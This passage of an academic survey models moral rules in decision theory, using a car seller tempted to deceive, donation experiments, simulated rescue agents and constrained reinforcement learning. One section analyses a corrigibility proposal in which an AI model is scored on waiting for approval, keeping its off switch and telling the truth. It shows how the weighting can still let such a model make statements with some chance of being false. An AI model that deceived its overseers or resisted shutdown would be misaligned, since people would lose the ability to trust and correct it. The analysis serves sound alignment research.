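| defects | 0(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3κ | 1(1 − κ) + κ = 1 | κ > 1/3 |

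An agent with a κ of 0.4 therefore cooperates with a defector, for a utility of 1.2 rather than 1, and defects against a cooperator, for a utility of 3.4 rather than 3. Defecting raises her own payoff by 2 against a cooperator but only by 1 against a defector, while the second term favours cooperation equally in both cases. This is an odd picture of a conscience, since most people would expect a half-moral person to be nicer to those who are nice to her.

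Alger and Weibull argue that evolution favours such preferences, assuming that material payoffs determine which preferences spread, that nobody can see anyone else's preferences, and that people may meet their own kind more often than by chance. Suppose everyone in a population does y and a few newcomers do x. If a newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ, her average payoff is (1 − σ)·π(x, y) + σ·π(x, x). An agent with κ = σ maximises exactly this payoff. If the residents have this κ and y is their best choice, no newcomer can earn more by doing something else. When people meet at random, σ is 0 and selfishness is stable.

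A later paper, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, gives a counterexample to this result and a way to repair it. It also shows that the result fails if people can randomise, or can settle into a pattern where the two do different things. This matters for the agent with a κ of 0.4, because two such agents can never both be content to choose the same act with certainty. If people can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as that of a regular altruist, who gives some weight to the other person's payoff. Such an altruist cares only about outcomes, so the evolutionary argument supports act values less strongly than it first appears to.

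The formula also covers only some rules. It counts against an act only if payoffs would be worse when everyone did it, so it doesn't count against a lie that leaves nobody worse off. A buyer and a seller also have different options, so to apply the formula to the car sale, we would have to imagine each person taking both roles.

### Choices that may not take effect

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, proposed a way to detect act values from choices alone, by varying the chance that a choice takes effect. In variant B of the car sale, suppose the seller puts her decision in a sealed envelope, which an assistant either opens and carries out, with probability p, or destroys unread. If no sale is worth 0 to her, her scores are

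disclose: 6p

deceive: 10p − c

She deceives if 4p is greater than c. If c is 2, she deceives only when p is above 1/2. When the sale is certain, lying gains her 4 and the penalty is 2, so she lies. When p is 1/4, the expected gain is only 1 but the penalty is still 2, so she is honest. If the penalty applied only when the deception took effect, p would multiply both the gain and the penalty and could never change her choice.

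Chen and Schonger prove, without assuming expected utility, that any purely outcome-based chooser behaves in this constant way. She needs only a complete and transitive ranking that respects *first-order stochastic dominance*, which means that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a lottery, and moving it between equally good outcomes does no harm. If she picks A over B at some value of p, B's outcome can't be better than A's, because then choosing B instead would have improved her lottery. So A's outcome is at least as good as B's, which makes A at least as good a choice at every other p.

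Many theories that give up Independence keep this condition, so the theorem covers most people with the preferences that Allais described. But it applies only if each option has a definite result once it takes effect. Someone who cares only about dollars may prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, then switch to the gamble when there is only a 34 per cent chance that her choice will count, so her choice depends on p even though she has no act value.

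A purely rule-based chooser doesn't change her choice with p either. Chen and Schonger model her as someone who puts duty first and uses outcomes only to choose between equally dutiful options. An example is a seller who never lies but picks the more profitable of two honest sales. She is a mixed agent, but the test can't detect this because she never trades duty against outcomes. The test also misses a seller with a c of 5, who discloses at every p. A choice that varies with p is therefore evidence of an act value, but a constant choice is little evidence either way.

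The test, like Brown's limits on rewriting rules, works only if we fix the description of outcomes in advance. Otherwise, "I wrote down a lie" could count as part of the outcome even after the assistant destroys the envelope.

### Two experiments on giving

Chen and Schonger ran the test with donations. In Zurich, participants aged 18 to 30 received 20 Swiss francs (10 in one classroom session) and decided how much to give to Doctors Without Borders. The experimenters first showed them a wheel with 16 numbers and opened the bin of a paper shredder to prove that it destroyed the paper. Each participant learned that their decision had either a 3 in 16 or a 15 in 16 chance of taking effect, then wrote the decision down and sealed it in an envelope. After the wheel stopped, the experimenters shredded the envelopes that didn't count. In those cases the charity received a fixed amount, which was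 nothing for some participants and the whole sum for others.

Shredding the envelopes kept anyone else from ever learning what those participants had chosen. It also destroyed most of the data, leaving the experimenters with envelopes from only 71 of the 264 participants. Chance determined which envelopes survived, so the loss shouldn't bias the comparison, but it makes the result imprecise. Participants gave 25 per cent of their money on average when their decision was likely to count and 38 per cent when it was unlikely to. In a regression, this difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although a test of the medians gives a p-value of 0.04.

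The second experiment was online, with 902 participants, mostly from the United States and India. They could share a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross, and their decisions had a 1, 5, 33, 66 or 100 per cent chance of taking effect. Average gifts rose from 18 per cent of the bonus when the decision was certain to take effect to 27 per cent when the chance was 1 per cent. The trend is significant at the 5 per cent level, but only at the 10 per cent level after controlling for characteristics such as age and religion. The effect is small, and the probability explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in gifts. In this experiment, the experimenters saw every decision, including those that didn't take effect.

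In one simple model of these data, each person has a duty to give some fraction D, and falling short of it lowers her score by k times the square of the shortfall. If she gives a fraction d, her score is p(1 − d) − k(D − d)², apart from a constant, and the best d is D − p/(2k). The online data imply that D is about 25 per cent and that p/(2k) is about 7 percentage points when p is 1, which gives the observed 18 per cent. As p falls, keeping the money is worth less while the duty stays the same, so the fraction she gives rises towards D.

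Chen and Schonger see a similar pattern in bone marrow registries. People are less likely to register if they come from ethnic groups whose members are more likely to be asked to donate. However, nobody assigned those chances at random, and the groups may differ in other ways. Experimental economists often have participants make many decisions and pay them for one chosen at random. If the two experiments do show an act value, this practice would make people look more generous than they are.

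### Fairness, inattention and image

The Zurich results are good evidence against the idea that donors were trying to give the charity a fair amount on average. Someone who wants it to receive an expected 4 francs will write down more than 4 if her decision probably won't count and the charity otherwise gets nothing. But if the charity otherwise gets everything, she should write down less as p falls, because it will probably do well without her. In fact, average gifts rose in both conditions as p fell, from 28 to 40 per cent where the charity otherwise got nothing and from 20 to 34 per cent where it otherwise got everything.

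Inattention is harder to exclude. People may not bother to think about a decision that will probably never matter and fall back on an easy, generous answer such as giving half. If so, they should spend less time on the decision. Chen and Schonger found that participants in Zurich spent about as long on it when p was low as when it was high. Online, where the researchers knew only how long the whole session took, participants were quicker when the decision was certain to count. But time is only a crude measure of thought, since a person can spend two minutes on a decision without weighing it carefully.

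The most serious alternative is that people give in order to look good, either to others or to themselves. In Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, the agents are outcome-based. They care about the good they do, what it costs them and what their choice reveals about their character. If the choice takes effect with probability p, an agent's score for doing good is

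p·(value of the good done − cost) + μ·(how good she looks)

where μ is how much she cares about her image. Dividing the score by p doesn't change her choice, but it turns μ into μ/p. Halving the chance that her choice counts therefore has the same effect as doubling her concern for her image. This is the same algebra as the seller's act cost. If deceiving would lower her opinion of herself by 2, she deceives only when p is above 1/2, even if she has no objection to deception as such.

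Shredding the envelopes prevents other people from judging the donor, but she still knows what she wrote. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty in theory, partly because economists usually model self-image as an investment with long-term consequences, but none of their treatments separates the two. Bénabou and Henkel's review of research on self-image lists truth-telling and generous answers to hypothetical questions among the behaviours that concern for self-image can produce. Concern for image also doesn't always have the same effect. In an experiment that Chen and Schonger contrast with their own, the recipients were in the room and couldn't tell whether chance or the giver had determined their payment, and givers became more generous as their decision became more likely to count.

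Bénabou and colleagues also tested how far concern for their image can make people look rule-bound. At the University of Bonn, 697 participants could take money for themselves or have the researchers donate 350 euros to treat five tuberculosis patients in India, enough to save one life on average. Some made a single choice between the donation and 100 euros. Others made 21 choices, with amounts from 0 to 200 euros, and the researchers would pick one at random to carry out. Someone who refuses every amount appears unwilling to let a person die at any price, but gives up only 100 euros on average if all the amounts are equally likely.

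The experimenters also varied how visible the choices were. In the low-visibility condition, even the experimenters could not connect a choice with a name. In the high-visibility condition, participants had to read their choices aloud to a committee of three. With low visibility, 59 per cent chose the donation over 100 euros when this was the only choice they made, against 48 per cent when it was part of the list. With high visibility, the order reversed, with 63 per cent choosing the donation in the single choice and 72 per cent on the list. Neither difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.065 and 0.070), but the reversal is significant at 1 per cent. In a follow-up with 366 other participants, who chose between money and a university shop voucher, the single choice and the list gave similar results.

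The reversal fits the theory. A list lets people look incorruptible without giving up much, which appeals to those who care a great deal about their image. But someone who cares only a little must claim to refuse quite large sums to look as good as a truly generous person, and may not bother. The Bonn experiment shows that concern for image can produce behaviour that looks like a strict rule. It doesn't show that this happened in Zurich, where participants had no audience and any concern for image would have had to be about how they saw themselves. Bénabou and colleagues also cite an overview of experiments that compare certain with random implementation, which reports generally ambiguous effects. Their model can explain this, because a chance that the choice won't count should matter only to people who care enough about their image. An act value that is large for some people and close to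 zero for others would also explain it.

The negative value the seller places on lying depends on what other sellers do if it comes from self-image, but not if it comes from duty. Lying when almost everyone is honest would reveal that she is unusually dishonest, while lying when almost everyone lies would reveal very little about her. An experimenter could therefore try to separate the two motives by holding p fixed and varying what participants learn about other people's choices, which neither of the donation experiments did. Even this might not separate them, because a person may think that her duty itself depends on what others do, as many people do about paying taxes or waiting in line.

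## Rules that exclude options or come first

An agent who assigns a negative act value to breaking a rule will still break it if enough is at stake. Many people who refuse to lie wouldn't recognise themselves in this description. They exclude lying from the options they consider, so they never weigh its profit. Rules that work this way are usually called *side constraints*, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An agent can treat people's rights as a goal and try to minimise violations, whoever commits them, or she can treat them as side constraints, which limit what she herself may do in pursuit of any goal. A seller who won't deceive one buyer even to stop her colleague from deceiving five treats honesty as a side constraint.

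A side constraint excludes options, but it need not be absolute, since something might still override it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, reads Nozick as holding that it is always wrong to violate someone's rights against coercion, but points to a footnote in which Nozick nearly retracts this.

### Filtering before maximising

In the most literal model, the agent first removes every act of a forbidden kind from her options, then picks the remaining one with the best outcome. Suppose the seller would make a profit of 10 by deceiving the buyer, 6 by disclosing the fault, or 7 by disclosing it and including a repair voucher, because buyers like vouchers. She rules out deception, then chooses to disclose the fault and include the voucher. She would make the same choice even if deception earned her a million, because she never compares that profit with the others.

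The procedure gives no answer if the filter removes every option. For example, if the seller has promised the same car to two buyers, every option breaks a promise, and she needs a further principle to choose between them.

Filtering also leaves her desire for money unchanged. A ban on false statements still permits a carefully worded true statement that gives the buyer the same false impression, and if that statement would bring in 9, she will choose it. An agent that optimises well among the permitted acts tends to choose the one most like the forbidden act. She could extend the ban to misleading truths, but statements can be more or less misleading, and a filter has to either permit or exclude each one.

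Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, built a filter of this kind into a simulated rescue vehicle. A user assigns it one victim, John, but it may come across others on the way. It can carry two people, each victim has a deadline, and a rule forbids entering hazard zones. The vehicle scores a state as

100 × (victims rescued) + 50 × (victims on board) − 100 × (victims dead) − hazard exposure − time used

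Suppose the vehicle has used 10 units of time, and John is 30 cells ahead and must be picked up by time 45. Another victim, Sheila, is 4 cells to the side. The agent first applies the filter, which allows the detour because Sheila is not in a hazard zone. It then compares its present state, which scores −10, with the state in which it has just picked up Sheila, which scores 50 − 14 = 36. An agent with only these two steps, which the researchers call *utilitarian-deontic*, therefore makes the detour. If John is 32 cells from Sheila, it will reach him at time 46, one unit too late.

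The *dutiful* agent has an additional filter that rejects any detour that would make it miss the assigned rescue. It calculates that with the detour it would reach John at 46, so it drives straight on. Once he is on board, it can still stop for somebody else.

In 1,000 random scenarios where entering a hazard zone took no extra time, the dutiful agent completed 81 per cent of its assigned rescues and the utilitarian-deontic agent 51 per cent. The dutiful agent also saved more people on average, 1.54 against 1.36. An extra restriction would not normally improve the result that the other agent was maximising. It probably did here because the score of 36 leaves out John's death, since he is still alive when Sheila gets in. An agent that looked further ahead might have gained much of this benefit without any rule about assignments.

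In the same simulations, an agent that ignored the hazard rule and went straight to the assigned victim succeeded every time, while one that obeyed the rule succeeded in about 81 per cent of scenarios. In this condition, driving through a hazard zone broke the rule but did no other harm. When each hazard cell took five extra units of time to cross, the obedient agent did better, succeeding in 81 per cent of scenarios against 73 per cent for the other agent. The filter works the same way in both conditions because it removes options before the agent considers their outcomes.

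### A cap on the average

A *constrained Markov decision process* has two signals, a reward and a cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. For the car sale, let each deception cost 1 and set the limit at 0.1 per sale, so that the seller may deceive at most 10 per cent of the time. If she deceives with probability q, her expected profit is

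6(1 − q) + 10q = 6 + 4q

This rises with q, so she deceives exactly 10 per cent of the time and earns 6.4.

Relaxing the limit by one percentage point would raise her profit by 0.04 per buyer, or 4 per deception. This implied price of the limit is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. If we replaced the limit with a charge of 4 for every deception, she would be indifferent between deceiving and disclosing, so the price alone wouldn't determine how often she lies. The limit does determine this, but to meet it exactly she has to randomise or keep count, for example by lying to every tenth buyer.

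This seller lies as often as the rule allows, so we wouldn't say that she refuses to lie. If one buyer in ten offers an unusually large gain from deception, she lies to that buyer, who may well be the person her lies hurt most. She can also tell more lies by making more honest sales, since the limit allows one lie in ten sales and ten in a hundred. A prohibition applies to each act by itself, so good behaviour elsewhere doesn't permit exceptions. Setting the limit at zero would create a real prohibition, but it would rule out every act with the slightest chance of deceiving anyone.

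The limit's effect also depends on when she applies it. Suppose deceiving a rich buyer brings in an extra 20 instead of 4, and one buyer in ten is rich. In the morning, she plans to deceive only the rich buyers, which keeps her within the limit because they make up 10 per cent of all buyers. If she applies the limit afresh when a rich buyer arrives, she may deceive him with a probability of only 10 per cent. She has to be a resolute chooser to carry out the morning's plan. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) contrasts constrained processes with agents who put one consideration strictly before another, for whom a single policy can be best from every starting point.

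A designer can limit the probability of a whole course of events instead of an average. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write such limits in a logic of time and probability. One of their rules requires a robot to have at least an 85 per cent chance of avoiding a hazard until it reaches its goal. Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the rule and works through the states one by one. In each state, it discards the acts that would take the probability of compliance below the required level, then picks the most rewarding act left. In a four-state example, the rule required at least a 40 per cent chance of reaching a certain state. The first policy had a 44 per cent chance of reaching it and a value of 69.98. Two changes to the policy raised these figures to 100 per cent and 71.05.

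The method can get stuck at a policy that no single change improves, although a better one exists. Trying acts at random sometimes helps, but with the 85 per cent rule, the method found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even at the best setting.

Once the agent can no longer comply with the rule, the algorithm allows every act, because nothing she does can change whether the rule is broken. Suppose the seller must tell no lie before the sale is complete, and the state records whether she has told one. After a single lie, she may tell as many as she likes. The infinite penalty of the previous section had the same defect, but a cap on the average doesn't, because every lie counts toward it.

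### Lexical priority

An agent with *lexical priority* compares options by the rule first and uses outcomes only to break ties, just as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. Unlike a filter, this method always gives an answer. If the careless seller must break either one promise or two, she breaks one. In the ordinary car sale, she chooses as a seller with a filter would, picking the more profitable of two honest sales.

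Such an order may have no utility function at all, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose that honesty, measured by how much of the truth the seller discloses, can take any value in a continuous range, and that she ranks honesty ahead of profit. If a function u represented her preferences, then for every level of honesty h we would have

u(h, profit 10) > u(h, profit 6)

There would therefore be a gap between these two numbers. For any higher level of honesty h′, even the less profitable option would have to beat both:

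u(h′, profit 6) > u(h, profit 10)

So the gaps for different levels of honesty could never overlap. But every gap on the number line contains a fraction, so each level of honesty would have its own fraction. This is impossible because all fractions fit in a single numbered list, while no such list can hold every value in a continuous range. Real numbers therefore can't represent the order.

The difficulty disappears if the first quantity comes in whole numbers and the second has a limit. When profit can't fall below 0 or exceed 10, the score

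profit − 11 × (number of lies)

gives exactly the lexical order, because one lie fewer is worth more than any possible profit. However, this works only for choices with certain results. A 0.1 per cent chance of telling a lie lowers the expected score by 0.011, or about a dollar, so a seller with this score would take the chance for two dollars. A seller with lexical priority would refuse it at any profit. Her preferences therefore break the Continuity condition of the expected-utility theorem.

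*Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that when Continuity fails, a list of utilities replaces the single utility function. The agent compares expected values in order, moving to the next only after a tie. The result holds for Markov decision processes if the agent's preferences about the future don't depend on the past. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give learning algorithms that maximise a first reward, then a second among the policies that do best on the first, and prove that the algorithms converge to the right policies.

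Exact ties are rare, though. If the seller's first priority is to minimise the chance of misleading the buyer, she can nearly always reduce it a little more by spending another hour on the service manual, so she never considers profit. The natural remedy is to treat any chance below 1 per cent as good enough. But this undermines the standard methods for solving Markov decision processes, which rely on the *Bellman equation* to compute the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. With a threshold, the best next act also depends on how much of that 1 per cent the agent has already used. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the Bellman equation does not apply here, that earlier methods therefore had no guarantees, and that some of them failed to reach the goal.

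Outcome-based agents can have lexical priorities too. Huemer cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Someone who holds this view still cares about outcomes but refuses to trade some of them for others, so a refusal to trade is not enough to show that a person has a rule-based part.

### Weighted sums under other names

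*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes a proposal for AI systems that centres on a score like "profit minus 11 per lie". An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it and shut it down. In the paper's basic model, an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off, and can also send messages. Five scores rate whether it waits, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and does its task well, in that order of importance. The score for truth is 1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.

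Nayebi's combination is a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights, although he calls it lexicographic. In the simplest case, where usefulness at the task runs from −1 to 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet his conditions. Telling a certain falsehood then lowers the sum by 2 × 4 = 8, and the two less important scores can add back at most 3 + 2 = 5. A certain falsehood is therefore never worthwhile, but only because Nayebi limits how useful the task can be. If a statement has a 10 per cent chance of being false and would raise usefulness by 1, the expected loss from dishonesty is only 0.8. An assistant that maximises the sum should then make the statement, whereas under a true lexical order it should stay silent.

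The gaps become harder to maintain when the assistant makes many choices in a row, because future gains add up. Nayebi's theorem for this case assumes that the gaps exceed a bound on those gains. With the weights above, this assumption holds only if the assistant values each step at less than 3 per cent of the one before. Other weights that meet his conditions can raise this limit, but to no more than a ninth. An assistant this short-sighted would be of limited use for long tasks.

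The name "deontic logic" can also be misleading, because this logic of obligation, permission and prohibition can model obligations that depend on outcomes. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) uses it to model an agent who doesn't know all the facts. The agent considers which worlds might result from each available act, and ought to do the act whose worlds have the highest average desirability.

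The main example is a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, nobody knows which, and water is rising. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither kills one. If desirability is measured by the number of survivors, blocking either shaft has an average of 5 and blocking neither has 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither. Most people would want this verdict, even though the rescuers can be sure that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a similar case, in which a physician can choose a drug that partly relieves a skin complaint or gamble on one of two others, one of which would cure it while the other would kill the patient.

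The logic handles uncertainty well, but it derives every obligation from how desirable the results are. To include a ban on lying, one would have to rewrite it as a preference over outcomes. Makarova and Abbas also use deontic logic, but their agent has a rule that operates separately from its reward.

### When the agent isn't sure the rule applies

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used uncertainty to argue against absolute rules. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Suppose that killing him is absolutely wrong if he doesn't realise what he is doing, but acceptable if he is doing it on purpose. An absolutist must then say how sure we must be that he is doing it on purpose before we may shoot. Many absolutists would reject the assumption about the skier, so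 Huemer prefers to ask how sure a court must be of someone's guilt before punishing them, given an absolute rule against punishing the innocent. In the car seller's case, the absolute rule is against false statements, and the seller is considering a statement that has probability p of being false.

If the rule forbids the statement whenever p is above zero, it forbids nearly everything the seller could say, because the seller can't be certain even of the car's age. Huemer observes that any act might break a forgotten promise, so an absolute rule against breaking promises would make every act wrong. Similarly, a court that refused to take any risk of convicting an innocent person could never convict anyone.

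If the rule applies only when p is exactly 1, it forbids almost nothing, because people are rarely completely certain. The seller could then say that the car has never been in an accident when she is 99.9 per cent sure that it has, if the sale is profitable enough.

The obvious compromise is to set a limit, say 5 per cent. Above it, the seller may not make the statement whatever she would gain, and below it, she may weigh the risk against the benefits. Now suppose she could say that the car has never been in an accident and that it has had only one owner. Each statement has a 4 per cent chance of being false, independently of the other, and each would do a great deal of good. Either one is permissible, whether or not she makes the other. But the chance that at least one is false is

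1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784

The pair is over the limit at 7.84 per cent, so the rule forbids making both statements. This conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not one does the other, then doing both is appropriate.

The problem also arises in reverse, for goods that take priority. Suppose a donor with 20,000 dollars believes that a new artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief, but only if the chance of producing one is above the limit. Two artists need 10,000 dollars each, and each has a chance just below the limit. Supporting either artist is a mistake, yet she ought to support both, because the chance that at least one of them succeeds is above the limit.

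One reply is that the two statements aren't morally independent. The seller used up most of her allowance on the first, so she may no longer make the second. This sounds reasonable for two statements but not for a whole career, because after one statement with a 4 per cent chance of being false, she has room for only about another 1 per cent for the rest of her life. Courts have the same problem on a larger scale. Even if they convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, they would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials. If each person instead has a separate allowance, a juror who once convicted a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence may need to be 99 per cent sure of guilt next time, while another juror in the same trial needs to be only 95 per cent sure.

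Limiting the risk to each *victim* seems more promising. The seller may then make any number of statements with a 4 per cent chance of being false, as long as no single buyer faces more than 5 per cent in total. This is close to how people think about medical risks. Huemer objects that this limit permits terrible acts if the agent chooses the victims at random. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and a soldier could end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Alternatively, the soldier could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it. The rule forbids the shooting but allows the destruction of a city, because each inhabitant faces only a 10 per cent risk. Similarly, a car seller could draw lots and defraud one buyer in every twenty-five.

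Other absolutists restrict the rule to what the agent intends, since people seem to know their own intentions better than they know the world. Huemer doubts that this is enough, because people may have unconscious intentions, and because someone can intend to harm a person who is only probably innocent, which raises the original question again. The restriction works better for lying than for killing. A lie in the usual sense is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and the seller generally knows what she believes, so an absolute ban on lying doesn't forbid honest mistakes.

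But belief comes in degrees as well. Suppose "believes to be false" means giving a statement a more than even chance of being false, and the seller gives each of two independent statements a 45 per cent chance. She may make each statement separately, but if she joins them with "and", the combined statement has a 70 per cent chance of being false, and the rule forbids it. An absolutist can accept this by insisting that the rule applies only to single assertions, never to sets of them. Writers do something similar when they stand by every sentence of a book and still expect it to contain mistakes somewhere. But then whether the seller breaks the rule depends on whether she joins the two statements or makes them in separate sentences. A ban on lies also doesn't stop her from avoiding the service records, so she needs another rule about taking care, which can hardly be absolute.

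*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) discusses the proposal that agents should ignore sufficiently small chances of doing wrong. This spares the seller from worrying about the car's age. But small risks still add up, and a thousand statements that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of being false have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one falsehood. Another proposal is to allow risky acts and compensate the victims when things go wrong, though work from Stockholm University on rights and risk finds this not entirely satisfactory. Under this proposal, the seller would give a refund whenever a statement turned out to be false. Buyers might be happy with that, but her rule against saying false things would no longer be absolute, because she could break it as long as she paid.

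Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute rules. If certainly breaking a rule has a finite weight W, then a chance p of breaking it has the weight p × W. Suppose W is 5 and each of the seller's two statements is worth 1 to her. If each has a 4 per cent chance of being false, the weight against it is 0.2, so making both brings her 2 against a weight of 0.4. The paradox disappears because there is no limit that the two statements could exceed together. In Seth Lazar's rewritten theory, the strength of a rule can also vary with the probability of breaking it.

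*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that uncertainty does not force this concession, because theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. The replies above suggest that they can do so only with some drawbacks. A ban on deliberate lies works fairly well if it applies to one assertion at a time. Absolute rules about what actually happens to people, such as never punishing the innocent, work much less well, because every workable institution eventually breaks them. Finite weights avoid these paradoxes, but they imply that a person would do what she says she would never do if the benefit were large enough.

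### Rules that yield when enough is at stake

*Threshold deontology* accepts this last consequence and tries to keep the rest of the rule intact. ("Deontology" is the philosophers' name for theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.) Let G be how much better the outcome would be if the agent broke the rule. She may break it only if

G > T

where T is a threshold well above the stakes of everyday life. With a T of 100, or 10,000 dollars, the seller won't lie to make an extra 4 on a car, but she may lie to a man with a gun who asks where his wife is.

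The formula can be read in two ways when the stakes exceed the threshold. Suppose one lie would prevent a loss of 103, and a second, unnecessary lie would bring in 4 more. If the rule lapses entirely above the threshold, the seller tells both lies, because 107 is more than 103. Few people would accept this, since an emergency that justifies one lie doesn't justify unrelated ones. A better version applies the threshold to each lie separately, so the seller tells only the first. A seller with an act value of −100 for each lie would make the same choice, because telling only the first scores 103 − 100 = 3, while telling both scores 107 − 200 = −93. In simple cases like this one, threshold deontology therefore gives the same choices as adding a large negative value for the act.

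The two can still differ under uncertainty. Suppose a statement is worth 1 and has a one in a million chance of being false. If the threshold stays at 100 however unlikely a falsehood is, the rule forbids the seller from making the statement and leads to the same paralysis as an absolute rule. To avoid this, the threshold has to shrink in proportion to the probability, so that she may speak whenever G is greater than p × T, which is equivalent to Huemer's finite weight. With a T of 100, she can make a statement worth 1 if its chance of being false is below 1 per cent.

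Critics object that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If T is 100, the seller must let someone lose 9,900 dollars rather than tell a lie, but she may lie if a stranger would also lose 200 dollars. It is hard to believe that the extra 200 dollars makes a forbidden act permissible. Defenders can answer that many useful concepts have vague boundaries. For example, nobody can name the exact height at which a person becomes tall. They can also point out that every finite weight implies such a tipping point.

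That answer is more convincing if the rule has a constant weight. At the tipping point, the lie and the loss then weigh the same, so it matters very little which the seller chooses, and it isn't surprising that a small addition changes the choice. The objection is stronger against a rule that excludes all weighing at 99 and counts for nothing at 101, because the lie itself is the same in both cases.

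Engineers face the same question when they decide how reliably a machine must follow a rule. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that a required probability can look arbitrary, but reply that in practice it often comes from the failure rates of components and a wider study of what is acceptable for the intended use. A car seller could similarly set T based on how much false statements have cost buyers in the past. The strength of her rule would then depend on how much harm lies usually do, so if she learned that lies were less harmful than she had thought, she would have a reason to tell more of them.

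## Habits and defaults weighed against planning

A seller who has told buyers about faults for thirty years may mention the gearbox before she has thought about profit. She discloses faults by habit unless she stops to work out something better, and she can have this habit without following a rule against lying or even disapproving of it. Some models represent such habits with a *default policy* instead of a rule. The policy sets the probability of each act before the agent weighs the outcomes, and the models penalize her for departing from it.

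### The cost of departing from a default

Let q(a) be the default probability of an act a, p(a) its probability after the agent has deliberated, and U(a) the expected value of its outcome. She chooses the p that maximises

Σ p(a)·U(a) − (1/β)·Σ p(a)·ln(p(a)/q(a))

The first sum is the expected value of what she does. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of p from q, which is zero when she follows the default exactly and grows as she moves away from it. The number β determines how large the penalty is for a given departure from the default, and *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) treats it as an exchange rate between information and utility.

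To find the best p, consider what she gains by adding a little probability to act a:

U(a) − (1/β)·(ln(p(a)/q(a)) + 1)

At the best p, this quantity is the same for every act she might do. Otherwise she could improve her total by shifting probability towards an act for which it is higher. Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = q(a)·exp(β·U(a)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) goes through the derivation in full and notes that the objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum. With β near 0, the agent just follows her default. With a very large β, she picks the act with the best outcome, like any other maximiser.

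For the car sale, odds are easier to work with than probabilities:

odds of deceiving = default odds × exp(β × gain from deceiving)

Suppose the seller has a 1 per cent default chance of deceiving, so the default odds are 1 to 99, and β is 1. Deceiving gains her 4, which multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 54.6. The odds become 54.6 to 99, a probability of about 36 per cent. If deceiving gained her 10, the odds would be about 222 to 1, and she would deceive 99.6 per cent of the time.

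A stronger habit of honesty doesn't do much to prevent lying, because the odds of lying grow exponentially with the gain. If her default chance of lying is 1 per cent, she is as likely to lie as not when the gain reaches about 4.6, or 460 dollars. If it is one in a million, the figure is still only about 1,380 dollars. The one exception is a default chance of exactly zero, which puts an infinite penalty on any chance of lying. She then never lies, however large the gain, and the default works like the filter in the previous section.

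In this formula, a default chance of 1 per cent has the same effect as giving lying an act value of −4.6/β, combined with some randomness in the choice. An ordinary act value stays the same however long she thinks, but this one shrinks towards zero as β grows. If β is 2, the act value is −2.3, and she lies for a gain of 4 about 97 per cent of the time. In variant B, where her choice takes effect with probability p, the expected gain is 4p. When p is 1/4 and β is 1, she lies less than 3 per cent of the time. Chen and Schonger's test would therefore detect an act value in a seller who has only a habit. This is a more precise version of the worry that their donors gave generously because they weren't paying much attention.

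### Where the default comes from

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) argue that departing from a default carries a penalty because no agent has time to examine every option. Their agent draws candidate actions at random from a distribution that reflects what it already knows about good choices. It accepts or rejects each candidate by a random test that favours high utility, and takes the first action it accepts.

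In a simplified version of the car sale, options occur to the seller one at a time, and 99 in 100 of them are to disclose. She always accepts deceiving when it occurs to her, because no option is better. She accepts disclosing with probability e⁻⁴, or about 2 per cent, because it is worth 4 less. This gives the same 36 per cent chance of deceiving as the formula, and she considers about 35 ideas on average before accepting one. If the gain from deceiving were 10, she would consider about 100. A higher β makes her more selective, so she searches for longer.

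On this account, the seller's default stores information about which acts tend to turn out well. She doesn't value it for its own sake, and she would have no use for it if thinking took no time or effort.

*Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (2015) also lets the agent adjust its default to do as well as possible on average over the environments it meets. The best default for a given pattern of behaviour is the average of that behaviour. This is a plausible account of how useful habits form, but the same process can erode an honest seller's honesty. Suppose all her sales are alike, and each year's behaviour becomes the next year's default. If her default starts at a 1 per cent chance of deceiving a buyer, she deceives 36 per cent of buyers in the first year and 97 per cent in the second.

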